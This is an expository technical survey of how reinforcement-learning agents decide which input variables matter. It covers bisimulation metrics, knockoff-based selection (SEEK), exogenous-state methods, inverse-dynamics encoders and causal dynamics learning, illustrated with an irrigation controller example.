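The same idea appeared earlier as a way of grouping states. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and is equally likely in both to lead to each group of bisimilar states. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup trace the notion to work by Milner and Park around 1980. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024), Larsen and Skou's theory, published in 1989, extended it to random processes. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003.

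The definition refers to itself, but an algorithm can resolve it. The algorithm starts with all states in one group and separates those with different rewards. It then keeps splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, until no group needs splitting. This is the controller's backward search applied to states instead of variables.

If $G$ is a sufficient state, any two states that agree on $G$ are bisimilar. Bisimulation can also merge states that no choice of variables would merge. Suppose the soil is so wet that rain changes neither today's reward nor tomorrow's moisture, and that one day's weather does not affect the next. Then a rainy morning and a dry one are bisimilar whenever the soil is that wet, even though the forecast matters at other times. Selecting variables means keeping the forecast in every state or dropping it from every state. The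 drawback of working with states is that splitting time grows with the cube of their number, and 20 yes-or-no channels already produce about a million states.

Exact matching is also fragile. If the chance of rain is 40 percent after one kind of morning and 41 percent after another, the two are usually not bisimilar, however little the difference matters. An agent that estimates these chances from data will almost never find two that match exactly. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the usual form of this *bisimulation metric*:

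$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(s,a,\cdot),\, T(s',a,\cdot)\big) \Big).$$

The first term is the difference in reward. $W_d$, the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, measures how much the two states' distributions over next states differ. If one distribution is piles of earth and the other is holes to fill, $W_d$ is the least total work needed to fill the holes, where moving a unit of earth from one state to another takes work equal to the distance $d$ between them.

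Take Table B, in which rain adds 2 to the reward of either action. Suppose that rain follows 60 percent of rainy days and 30 percent of dry days, that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that watering has no effect on later days. Let $d$ be the distance between a rainy morning and a dry one. Their rewards differ by 2. Their chances of rain tomorrow differ by 0.3, and that much probability has to move a distance $d$, so

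$$d = 2 + 0.9 \times 0.3\,d \approx 2.74.$$

An algorithm can reach this number by starting from 0 and applying the formula repeatedly, which gives 2, then 2.54, then 2.69.

The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. A designer can therefore limit the error in values by merging only states that lie within a chosen distance of each other. The limit can be loose because the formula takes the largest difference over all actions, including bad ones. Under Table A, with each day's weather independent of the last, the distance between a rainy morning and a dry one is 10, because skipping earns 10 on one and 0 on the other, but their optimal values differ by only 4.

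*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extend the distance to pairs of states from different MDPs. Such a distance could help a weather company apply findings from simulated fields to a customer's field, since it measures how closely the two resemble each other. Walsh and colleagues had already suggested inexact matching for this kind of transfer.

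### Early methods for finding the variables

An agent that doesn't know the MDP has to find these variables from experience. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Regularization and Feature Selection in Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*, approximated the value of a state by a weighted sum of its variables. If there are many variables and little data, the weights fit noise. Kolter and Ng added a LASSO penalty, which charges an amount $\beta$ for each unit of weight and pushes the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero. Their weights $w$ satisfy

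$$w = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Phi u - (R + \gamma \Phi' w)\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert u \rVert_1,$$

where $\Phi$ holds the variables at each recorded step, $\Phi'$ holds them one step later and $R$ holds the rewards. The weights appear on both sides because the estimate of today's value relies on the estimate of tomorrow's. This makes the problem harder than ordinary LASSO, and Kolter and Ng wrote an algorithm that adds and removes variables one at a time. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of candidate variables. But a weighted sum can't represent an exclusive-or unless a designer supplies the combination as an extra variable, and the method evaluates one given policy at a time.

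Another approach is to learn which variables influence which. In a *factored MDP*, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on a small set of others, its parents. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) treats finding the parents as a choice between weather forecasters. A newcomer to a town hears $k$ forecasters give a chance of rain each morning and wants to know whom to trust, but sees only whether it rained, never the true chance. If the true chance is 40 percent, then over enough days a forecaster who always announces 40 percent will have an average squared error of about 0.24, and one who always announces 60 percent will have about 0.28, so the newcomer can tell which is better.

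In the algorithm of Diuk and colleagues, the learner makes a prediction only when the remaining forecasters nearly agree. Otherwise it admits that it doesn't know, observes the weather and updates the errors. It drops a forecaster whose error is clearly larger than another's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its predictions are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and the number of days on which it declines to predict is at most of order

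$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

Diuk and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the adaptive version, each forecaster learns from a different set of variables, and the days it needs to learn add to the total. With 20 channels and at most two parents for each variable, there are 190 possible pairs, each with its own forecaster. The bound for the best earlier method grew with the square of the number of forecasters.

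They also tried the method on a LEGO robot that had to cross a surface where its controls worked normally in some regions and in reverse in others. Four simulated sensors divided the surface in different ways, and only one matched the regions. A robot that had to identify the right sensor learned the same policy as a robot whose designers had specified that sensor. A robot that used all four sensors together also learned to reach the goal, but its total reward fell below −28 on the way. With a wrong sensor, the robot never learned to reach the goal.

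A learner of this kind still models every variable, including useless ones. Guo and Brunskill (2017), in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, give the example of making tea near a window. The sky is complicated to predict, but the task requires only the temperature of the water. Their algorithm first assumes that each variable has only one parent (a variable that influences its next value), ignores any variables it can't model that way, and acts on the rest. It then allows two parents, then three, reconsidering the ignored variables each time. The amount of experience it needs grows exponentially with the largest number of parents that any necessary variable has, however many parents the sky has. For yes-or-no variables, two parents have 4 combinations of values and ten have 1,024.

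Guo and Brunskill's algorithm has to reconsider because an agent that has seen only one value of a variable can't tell what the variable affects. Their guarantee also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time on average. They report that Kroon and Whiteson (2009) selected variables in factored MDPs only after solving the task, to reuse the selection elsewhere.

### Comparing channels with deliberate fakes

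Ma and colleagues' algorithm, SEEK, works entirely from past records and doesn't require a factored model or a weighted sum. Its main tool is the *knockoff*, a fake copy of a channel that shows how well a useless channel of the same kind would predict the reward. This comparison helps because, with hundreds of channels, a few will seem to predict the reward by luck. Candès and colleagues published the technique in its present form in 2018.

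A program builds the fakes without using the rewards. Each fake must relate to the other channels as the original does, so that swapping a channel with its fake leaves the joint distribution unchanged. For example, a fake temperature reading has the same correlation with humidity as the real reading. But once the real channels and the action are known, the fakes add no information about the reward.

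SEEK first assigns the recorded time steps to $K$ subsets in rotation, because the theory of knockoffs assumes independent observations and Tuesday's soil moisture is similar to Monday's. With $K = 5$, one subset gets mornings 1, 6, 11 and so on. Observations that far apart are closer to independent.

Within each subset, SEEK separates the records by action and builds fakes for each group. Otherwise, if the old policy used a channel to choose actions, that channel could seem to predict the reward when only the action did. Separating by action can also reveal relevance that simple correlation misses, as it can with the forecast under Table A. Among watered mornings alone, the reward is 6 when dry and 4 when wet, so the forecast helps predict the reward.

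SEEK then trains a predictor, such as LASSO or a random forest, on the real and fake channels together. It measures the importance $Z_j$ of each real channel and $\tilde Z_j$ of its fake, takes the largest value of each over the actions and computes $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$. A useless channel is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so its $W_j$ is as often negative as positive. The number of channels with scores below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above $t$. SEEK sets its threshold at

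$$\tau = \min\big\{ t > 0 : \#\{j : W_j \le -t\} \le q\, \#\{j : W_j \ge t\} \big\},$$

and keeps every channel with a score of at least $\tau$. Here $q$ is the target for the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrongly selected channels among all those selected.

Suppose ten channels score 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, and $q$ is 0.2. At a threshold of 1, two scores are at or below −1 and seven are at or above 1, and the ratio 2/7 exceeds $q$. At a threshold of 2, the ratio is 1/6, which is below $q$, so SEEK keeps six channels. A stricter version called knockoffs+ adds 1 to the numerator and would keep only the top five.

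The looser rule gives weak protection to someone who is testing only a few channels. It controls a modified rate, which divides the number of useless channels selected by the total number selected plus $1/q$. With $q = 0.1$, a procedure that always selected a single useless channel would have a modified rate of 1/11 and meet the target. Knockoffs+ controls the ordinary rate, but at $q = 0.1$ it must select either at least ten channels or none. Both rules suit an engineer with hundreds of candidates better than the owner of a field with one new forecast.

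Once SEEK has found the channels that predict the reward, it repeats the whole test with fresh comparisons to find channels that predict the next value of each selected channel, and adds any it finds. It stops when a round adds no channels, which takes at most as many rounds as there are channels. Finally, SEEK keeps the channels that were selected in enough of the $K$ subsets, for example at least half.

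A channel can also qualify by more than one route. Rain affects the reward directly and through tomorrow's soil moisture, so SEEK can miss one of these links and still identify rain as relevant through the other. Ma and colleagues call this "the blessings of multiple paths". They prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, SEEK recovers exactly the minimal sufficient state. One condition is that the process doesn't change over time, which seasonal changes in a field would violate. They suggest detecting when the process changed and running SEEK separately on each period between changes.

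### Tests with known answers

Ma and colleagues illustrated the need for the backward step with a simulated 20-variable task. Variable 1 affects the reward, and variable 2 affects the next value of variable 1. Variables 3 to 11 depend only on their own past values, as the distant temperature does. Variables 12 to 20 are pure noise. The minimal sufficient state is therefore {1, 2}.

In 20 simulations with a false discovery target of 0.3, a method that searched only for predictors of the reward most often selected {1}, missing the indirect influence of variable 2. A method that searched for predictors of the reward and of every variable's next value most often selected {1, 2, …, 11}, because variables 3 to 11 predict themselves. SEEK most often selected {1, 2}.

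Missing variable 2 was harmless in this task, since policies that used only variable 1 earned about the same reward as policies that used both in larger versions with 600 to 1,000 variables. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, selecting on reward alone found only one of the eight necessary variables. With added noise variables, the resulting policies earned roughly 680 less reward than policies that used every variable, including the noise. SEEK found all eight necessary variables and earned slightly more reward than the policies that used every variable.

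SEEK also needs a lot of data. In the 20-variable task, it found on average 71 percent of the two necessary variables with 50 runs of 150 steps, and 98 percent with twice as much data. At one step per morning, the irrigation controller would need about 20 years to collect even the smaller amount. The results also depended on the number of subsets. With 200 runs, SEEK found both variables when it chose the number itself, typically four or five. When Ma and colleagues fixed the number at 20, SEEK found only half of the necessary variables because each subset was too small.

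A later study, *Where to Intervene* (2025), uses knockoffs to select among an agent's actions instead of its inputs. In the irrigation example, the agent would be a controller with hundreds of valves, only a few of which affect the crop.

### Sepsis records and the limits of an offline estimate

Ma and colleagues also applied SEEK to hospital records of patients with sepsis, where nobody knows the correct selection of variables. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The records hold 47 variables for each patient. Five dose levels for each treatment make 25 possible actions, and the reward is the inverse of a score for organ failure. They learned a policy from each selection of variables and estimated the reward it would produce.

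| Selection method | Variables kept | Estimated total reward |
|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 3 | 0.31 |
| Predictors of reward only | 2 | −0.01 |
| LASSO on action values | 3 | −1.26 |
| Predictors of reward and next state, with knockoffs | 45 | −1.96 |
| Predictors of reward and next state, with a random forest | 46 | −2.16 |
| None | 47 | −2.34 |

The three variables SEEK selected included urine output over the last four hours and total urine output. Selecting on reward alone found the four-hour output but missed the total. An earlier study of sepsis treatment had also found both important, for a learned policy and for doctors' own decisions, which gives the selection some independent support.

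The rewards in the table are offline estimates, since no doctor treated patients with these policies. Ma and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits a prediction of a given policy's future reward to the recorded transitions. This lets researchers compare policies without risk to patients. The estimates are trustworthy if the records contain whatever influenced both treatment and outcome, and enough cases of each treatment the policy would choose. Researchers can't tell from the estimates whether the records meet these conditions. For example, if doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked worse, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, fluid would seem more harmful than it is.

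Ma and colleagues note that such estimates also become less accurate as variables are added. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) explains that the histories two policies produce can look very different when described by many variables, but similar when described by only the relevant ones. With only the relevant variables, the records more closely resemble what the new policy would encounter, so its value is easier to estimate. Some of the gap between 0.31 and −2.34 may therefore come from the evaluation and not from the treatment.

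The estimates also have mixed signs, which is another reason for caution. Organ failure scores are never negative, so total rewards should all have the same sign, whether "inverse" means one divided by the score or minus the score. Unless Ma and colleagues rescaled the rewards, some of the estimates are impossible. The table is better evidence that a few variables can support a reasonable policy than of how much patients would gain.

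### Predictors that never change a decision

Table B is a direct objection to the predictive view. The forecast has no value there, but it predicts the reward, so it belongs to the minimal sufficient state. With enough data, SEEK would keep both the forecast and the hail warning.

The size of the excess depends on what the agent tries to preserve. Walsh and colleagues compared three standards in a grid task with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action raised the colour value, with a penalty that grew with the current value. To preserve the value of every action, the agent had to keep both coordinates and the colour. To preserve only the best action and its value, it could drop the colour. To preserve only the best action, it needed just one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone produced a worse policy.

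Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal action values can depend on fewer variables than the minimal sufficient state contains. Suppose the controller could also buy water from a tanker, at a price that varies but is always too high. A sufficient state includes this price, because it affects the reward for buying, and also includes the price of diesel if that predicts tomorrow's water price. The optimal action values depend on today's water price, because buying is one of the actions. They don't depend on the diesel price, because the controller will never buy tomorrow either. The best action depends on neither price, because buying is never the best choice.

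A predictor that never changes the decision can still help the controller learn. Suppose hail strikes one morning in 20 and lowers the reward by 30, while watering yields 1 more than skipping. If the controller compares 20 watered mornings with 20 skipped ones, the watered mornings will have had more hail about a third of the time. A single extra hailstorm lowers their average by 1.5, which is enough to make skipping look better. A controller with the hail warning can avoid this mistake by comparing only hail-free mornings. The warning would also become decision-relevant if the owner later installed a net that the controller could draw over the crop.

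The predictive approach also has the practical advantage that an engineer can apply it before anyone has solved the task. Some optimal policy uses only the minimal sufficient state, so channels outside that state add no value once the agent has the channels inside it. An engineer with hundreds of channels could use SEEK to shortlist some, then check which of those would change the controller's decisions.

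The shortlist's quality depends on the records. If the controller has always watered, its records under Table A still show that rain predicts the reward, because watering earns 6 on dry days and 4 on rainy ones. If watering earned 5 in any weather, rain would affect the reward only on mornings when the controller skipped watering. The records would include no such mornings, so SEEK would drop the forecast.

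## Relevance as something the agent's actions can influence

The irrigation controller can change how wet its soil is, but not whether it rains. Some researchers use this difference to divide what an agent observes into an *endogenous* part, which its actions can influence, and an *exogenous* part, which changes regardless of what the agent does. They want the agent to spend its effort on the endogenous part. In its simplest form, this view implies that every weather channel is irrelevant, which is wrong for the controller in Table A. But the case for the view is stronger than this mistake suggests, and some methods built on it avoid the mistake.

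### The case for ignoring what the agent cannot change

Most of what an agent senses may be beyond its control. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that walks along a path beside a pond and sees through a camera. The agent controls only its own position, but the camera also shows ducks, passers-by, swaying trees and changing light. If the path has 10 positions and five ducks can each be in any of 10 places, the ducks alone have 100,000 arrangements. An agent that treats every distinct scene as a separate state then has a million states to learn about, when 10 would be enough.

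The agent can't average the ducks away like camera static, because a duck is usually close to where it was a second ago. Any method that learns by predicting the next image will therefore learn about ducks. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) make the same point about a divided motorway in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. A program that learns to reconstruct the view from a car will represent every arrangement of the traffic on the far side of the barrier, although that traffic can't get in the car's way.

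Uncontrollable variables also add noise to the reward. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns the quickest way to work. Most of the journey time depends on what other drivers do. A good turn on a congested day can look worse than a bad turn on a quiet one, so the car needs many trips to learn which turn is better.

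An agent can also learn what it controls before it has received any reward. Efroni and colleagues point out that bisimulation merges all states into one at that stage, because they all look equally unrewarding. Knowledge of what actions do also stays valid when the task changes. If the owner of the field plants a different crop, the reward function changes, but opening the valve still adds the same amount of water to the soil.

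### Removing the uncontrollable part of the reward

Dietterich and colleagues encountered the problem in mobile phone networks. An operator adjusts each cell's settings to minimize the number of users with slow connections. But that number depends heavily on how many customers are nearby and what they are doing, which the operator doesn't control.

Let $x$ be the exogenous part of the state and $e$ the rest. For the field, $x$ is the weather and $e$ is the soil moisture. The definition requires the transition probabilities to factor as

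$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a) = P(x' \mid x)\; P(e' \mid e,x,a).$$

Tomorrow's weather depends only on today's weather, while tomorrow's moisture may depend on today's moisture, today's weather and the action. Dietterich and colleagues also assume that the reward is a sum of two terms, $r_{exo}(x)$ and $r_{end}(e,x,a)$. They prove that the best achievable return with $h$ steps left then splits in the same way:

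$$V(e,x;h) = V_{exo}(x;h) + V_{end}(e,x;h),$$

$$V_{exo}(x;h) = r_{exo}(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{exo}(x';h-1)],$$

$$V_{end}(e,x;h) = \max_a \big( r_{end}(e,x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{end}(e',x';h-1)] \big).$$

The equation for $V_{exo}$ has no maximisation because the agent's actions do not affect that part of the return. Any policy optimal for the endogenous rewards alone is therefore optimal for the whole task.

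In Table B, rain adds 2 to the reward for either action, so $r_{exo}$ is 2 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones. The remaining reward is 6 for watering and 3 for skipping, whatever the weather. A controller that learns from this remainder can compare the two actions without first averaging over rainy and dry days.

To find out when the split speeds up learning, Dietterich and colleagues consider an agent that estimates the value of a fixed policy by running it $N$ times from the same start and averaging the returns. If $B$ is the return of a single run, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

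$$N \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)}{\delta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The required number of runs is proportional to the variance. Since $B$ is the sum of an exogenous return $B_x$ and an endogenous return $B_e$, its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(B_x) + \mathrm{Var}(B_e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e)$. Learning from $B_e$ alone therefore lowers the bound exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e).$$

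If traffic accounts for 90 percent of the variance in journey times and is uncorrelated with the rest, removing it cuts the required number of trips by 90 percent. But if high exogenous rewards tend to coincide with low endogenous ones, the two partly cancel in the total, and removing one makes the reward vary more.

### Finding the split, and how much it helped

Sometimes an engineer knows which variables are exogenous. If not, a program has to find them in records of past steps. Dietterich and colleagues look for combinations of channels that satisfy

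$$I\big(x' ; (e,a) \mid x\big) < \varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the action and the other variables improve a forecast of $x'$ once $x$ is known. For tomorrow's weather, the improvement should be zero. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so they substitute a partial correlation, which is a reliable test of independence if the variables follow a joint normal distribution but can miss other kinds of dependence. Their global algorithm starts by assuming that everything is exogenous and reduces the number of dimensions until the condition holds. A faster stepwise algorithm adds one dimension at a time.

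The program then fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from $x$, subtracts the prediction, and trains the agent on what is left. A poor fit does no lasting harm, because any amount that depends only on the weather is the same for every policy. Mistaking soil moisture for an exogenous variable would be much worse. The regression would then predict the reward for well-watered soil, and subtracting that prediction would leave little reward for watering. The program could make this mistake if the controller hardly varied its actions while gathering the records. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how an agent should explore to learn the split.

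The phone network simulator used five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent chose the signal strength at which a user could switch to another frequency band. Q-learning on the endogenous reward settled on a policy after 165 steps. By then, Q-learning on the full reward had achieved 73 percent of the same improvement over the manufacturer's settings, and it took another 90 steps to catch up.

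A second test was designed to violate the variance condition. It had one exogenous and one endogenous variable, with rewards that tended to move in opposite directions. $\mathrm{Var}(B_x)$ was 0.235, less than $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e)$ at 0.388, so the theory predicted that splitting the reward would slow learning. Learning did slow for an agent that used the true split. But agents that used the splits found by the two algorithms learned about as fast as the full-reward learner, because the algorithms had found more exogenous structure that the test's designers hadn't noticed.

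In a task with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, both algorithms led to much faster learning than the full reward did, and learning with the global algorithm was faster even than with the true split. The last two tests show only early progress, because Q-learning would have needed to run much longer to find the best policy in either. All three tests were simulations, and the strong results came from tasks in which the agent's actions explained only part of the reward.

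Trimponias and Dietterich returned to the subject in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), which defines exogenous variables using causal graphs but keeps the same split between exogenous and endogenous variables.

### Learning what is controllable from the actions alone

The algorithms of Dietterich and colleagues work with linear combinations of the inputs, which is no use for separating a walker from a pond full of ducks in a camera image. Efroni and colleagues introduced a model for such cases, the *exogenous block MDP*. Behind each image is a hidden state with two parts, the endogenous $s$ and the exogenous $\xi$. They start independently and evolve separately:

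$$T(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\; T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

The word "block" refers to a further assumption that no two hidden states can produce the same image. A good enough decoder could therefore determine the walker's position from any single image.

One way to learn such a decoder is *inverse dynamics*. A forward model predicts the result of an action, while an inverse model takes the observations before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took. The ducks swim in the same way whether the agent steps forwards or back, so they don't help predict the action and the model can ignore them.

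However, predicting a single action from consecutive observations can discard too much information. Suppose the irrigation controller's inputs include a small light that shows whether the valve opened at the last decision. The light alone reveals yesterday's action, so a one-step inverse model can ignore soil moisture. A *multi-step inverse model* predicts an action taken several steps earlier. After three mornings, the light shows only the most recent action, so the model needs soil moisture to infer the earlier ones.

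The algorithm that Efroni and colleagues built on this idea keeps a list of action sequences, which they call paths, and lengthens them one step at a time:

1. It extends every path on the list by every possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of the extended paths at random, follows it from the start without reacting to anything it sees, and records the final image.
3. It trains a classifier to identify the path from the final image.
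4. If the classifier can't tell two paths apart, they must lead to the same endogenous state, and the algorithm deletes one of them.

For the walker, "forwards, back" and "back, forwards" both end where they began, so the algorithm drops one of them. At every path length, it keeps about one path to each place the agent can reach, however many arrangements of ducks there are. The agent must follow each path without reacting to what it observes. If it changed course whenever a duck came near, the ducks' positions would reveal which path it was following, and the classifier would learn to use them.

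Efroni and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated combination lock with ten actions at each step, where the agent earned the full reward only by getting every step right. Irrelevant bits in the input flipped at random. The algorithm solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed at 5 steps. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, it solved locks of 5 and 10 steps but no longer ones. Bisimulation, a one-step inverse model, and a method that learns to distinguish real transitions from made-up ones all failed at every length. The last of these tends to create a separate state for every arrangement of the noise. Each method had up to 500,000 attempts.

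The guarantee behind these results requires endogenous dynamics that are nearly deterministic, and an agent that can return to the start whenever it likes. A field has no restart button. Lamb and colleagues removed that requirement with an algorithm called AC-State, which learns from one continuous stream of experience. It trains an encoder $\phi$, which turns each observation $o$ into one of a limited number of codes, together with a predictor $f$ that sees two codes recorded $k$ steps apart. The encoder's loss is

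$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log f\big(a_t \mid \phi(o_t),\, \phi(o_{t+k}),\, k\big) \big],$$

averaged over gaps $k$ from 1 up to some maximum. The loss is small when the predictor assigns a high probability to the action that the agent really took. Among encoders with the smallest possible loss, AC-State looks for the one with the fewest codes, and this pressure squeezes out the ducks. Lamb and colleagues used it to locate a robot arm under changing light, to explore a maze that other agents were also moving through, and to navigate a simulated house, all without any reward.

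The data must come from a policy that doesn't depend on the exogenous part. If the controller had skipped watering whenever rain was forecast, the forecast would help predict its actions, and the encoder would keep the forecast whether or not it mattered to anything else.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two flaws in the theory. One is in the claim by Lamb and colleagues that if the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within $D$ steps, then gaps of up to $D$ steps are enough. In a counterexample with four states and $D = 3$, the encoder merges two states that it could tell apart only with a gap of 4. The necessary gap can be as long as roughly $D^2$ steps, but gaps of up to $2D^2 + D$ steps are always enough if any are.

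Sometimes no gap between observations is long enough to make the encoder separate all the states it should. If every move takes the agent from a white square to a black one or back, the predictor can work out the final square's colour from the starting square and the number of steps. The encoder can then give a white square and a black one the same code without increasing the loss. Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. If two squares that lead to different places share a code, that prediction becomes uncertain. Because the forward model predicts codes instead of images, the encoder still doesn't need to represent details the agent can't influence. They prove that, with this addition and long enough gaps, the encoder with the smallest loss and fewest codes is a correct one.

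### The weather objection

Rain is as uncontrollable as the ducks, yet ignoring it costs the controller 2.4 a day under Table A.

Financial trading is a more extreme case. A small trader's orders don't move the market, so prices are exogenous, but a trader who ignored them would have no basis for deciding when to buy or sell. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) also divides the state by controllability but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It assumes that the agent already knows how its actions affect the endogenous part, so in trading most of the effort has to go into learning how the exogenous part behaves. The same could hold for irrigation, since an engineer can measure the valve's output in an afternoon, while learning the local weather takes years. Weather records are also valid whatever the controller was doing at the time, even if they predate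 it.

The objection does not apply to the split by Dietterich and colleagues, despite their paper's title. The exogenous state $x$ appears in $V_{end}(e,x;h)$, in the endogenous reward and in the transition to the next endogenous state. Subtracting 3 from every reward in Table A on dry days and 7 on rainy days does not remove the effect of the weather. Watering then earns 3 when it is dry and −3 when it rains, while skipping earns −3 and 3. No other subtraction would remove it either, because watering beats skipping by 6 on dry days and loses by 6 on rainy ones, so the controller still has to see the weather to choose well. In the experiments of Dietterich and colleagues, every learner observed the entire state, and only the reward differed.

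Exogenous block MDPs are more vulnerable, depending on what the rain affects. If rain wets the soil, it breaks the assumption that $s'$ depends only on $s$ and the action, so rain isn't exogenous in this model, even though nobody can control it. Lamb and colleagues accept this consequence. They reserve the word "exogenous" for things that can never interact with the agent, a stricter definition than that of Dietterich and colleagues, and they say the encoder should keep information about an obstacle in a robot arm's way. But treating rain as endogenous causes another difficulty, because their guarantee requires the endogenous state to evolve deterministically, and rain doesn't.

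A multi-step inverse model might still retain information about rain, but this isn't guaranteed. If the soil is wetter than it was yesterday, either the controller watered it or it rained, so the model can predict the controller's action more accurately with information about rain.

Rain could also affect only the reward, as it does in Table A, where today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. This fits the definition of an exogenous block MDP, which restricts the transitions but lets the reward depend on anything in the observation. An encoder trained to predict actions doesn't need to keep the weather to do so here, and an agent that planned with the encoder's output alone would lose the full 2.4 a day. Efroni and colleagues allow for this by having their agent plan with the small model it has learned only if the reward depends on the endogenous state alone. Otherwise, the agent uses the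 paths only to reach every part of the task, and learns its policy from the full observations with a different algorithm. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses a related model in which the reward depends only on the endogenous part, so the weather in Table A couldn't count as exogenous.

The main danger is using a method outside the conditions its designers set. An engineer who reads that an encoder "discards irrelevant information" and connects it to a weather feed may not notice that the guarantee holds only if the weather doesn't affect the agent's goals.

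### Keeping what changes the effect of an action

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstractions* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) takes an intermediate position. Its method, *causal dynamics learning*, sorts variables into three classes. *Controllable* variables are those the agent's actions can change, directly or through other variables. *Action-relevant* variables are beyond the agent's control but influence the controllable ones. All others are *action-irrelevant*, and the method drops only these. In the paper's example of a robot, two doors and a clock on the wall, it drops the clock and keeps both doors. In the field, soil moisture is controllable, and rain is action-relevant because it changes the moisture. Air pressure must also be kept if the remaining variables are to predict tomorrow's rain.

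To sort the variables, a program must learn which ones influence which. For each pair, it tests whether the present value of one is needed to predict the next value of the other, given the action and all the remaining variables. If the prediction is just as good without it, there is no causal link. Training a separate model for every comparison would take too long, so a single network makes all the predictions, with a mask that hides the variable being tested.

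A model without the needless links is also more robust. An ordinary network lets every variable influence every prediction, so it may learn a chance correlation between the clock and a door. If the clock later shows a time that never occurred in training, the network's predictions about the door can go wrong too. The causal model avoids this because it has no link from the clock to the door. However, someone has to supply it with meaningful variables, since Stone leaves raw images to future work.

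Stone contrasts the method with bisimulation, which depends on the reward. A robot that has learned to open door A may have merged all the states that differ only in door B, and must start again when it has to open door B. Causal dynamics learning keeps both doors and can serve either task, but it also keeps more than any one task needs. In the field example, it would keep the valve light because the controller completely determines it, even though the light is irrelevant to whether to water once the soil moisture is known.

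Ignoring the reward can also make an agent discard information it needs. Suppose the pump runs on electricity whose price changes every morning. On an expensive day, it may be better to leave a slightly dry field until tomorrow. The price doesn't affect the soil or anything else the controller can change, so causal dynamics learning classes it as action-irrelevant and drops it. Dietterich and colleagues' split places the price in the endogenous reward, because the controller pays it only if it waters.

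The table compares these rules, assuming that rain wets the soil and that the last three channels are unrelated to the rain and to one another.

| Channel | Keep only what actions can change | Causal dynamics learning | Endogenous problem of Dietterich and colleagues | Can change the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve light | Keep | Keep | Keep | No |
| Rain | Drop | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Electricity price | Drop | Drop | Keep | Yes |
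| Hail warning | Drop | Drop | Drop | No |
| Temperature in a distant city | Drop | Drop | Drop | No |

An engineer could fix causal dynamics learning by treating the reward as one more variable to predict. The controller's actions change the reward, so the reward is controllable. The electricity price then becomes action-relevant because it influences the reward. But hail influences the reward too, so the method would keep the hail warning as well as the price. The result is close to the sufficient state that Ma and colleagues look for. Subtracting the exogenous reward removes the hail warning again, because hail lowers the reward equally for both actions.

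A channel the agent can't control is worth having only if it changes the difference between the results of one action and another. Some channels do this and still have no value, such as a rain forecast when rain makes watering less useful but never the worse choice.

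## Letting the learner weight its own inputs

Most learning agents have no separate test of whether an input is relevant. Their designers connect every channel to the learner, which attaches a weight to each input. Training should then push the weights on useless inputs towards zero. If this works, the owner of the field can connect the weather feed and wait for training to set its weight.

The simplest such learner predicts a number $y^*$ as a weighted sum of its inputs and corrects the weights after each error:

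$$\delta = y^* - \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i.$$

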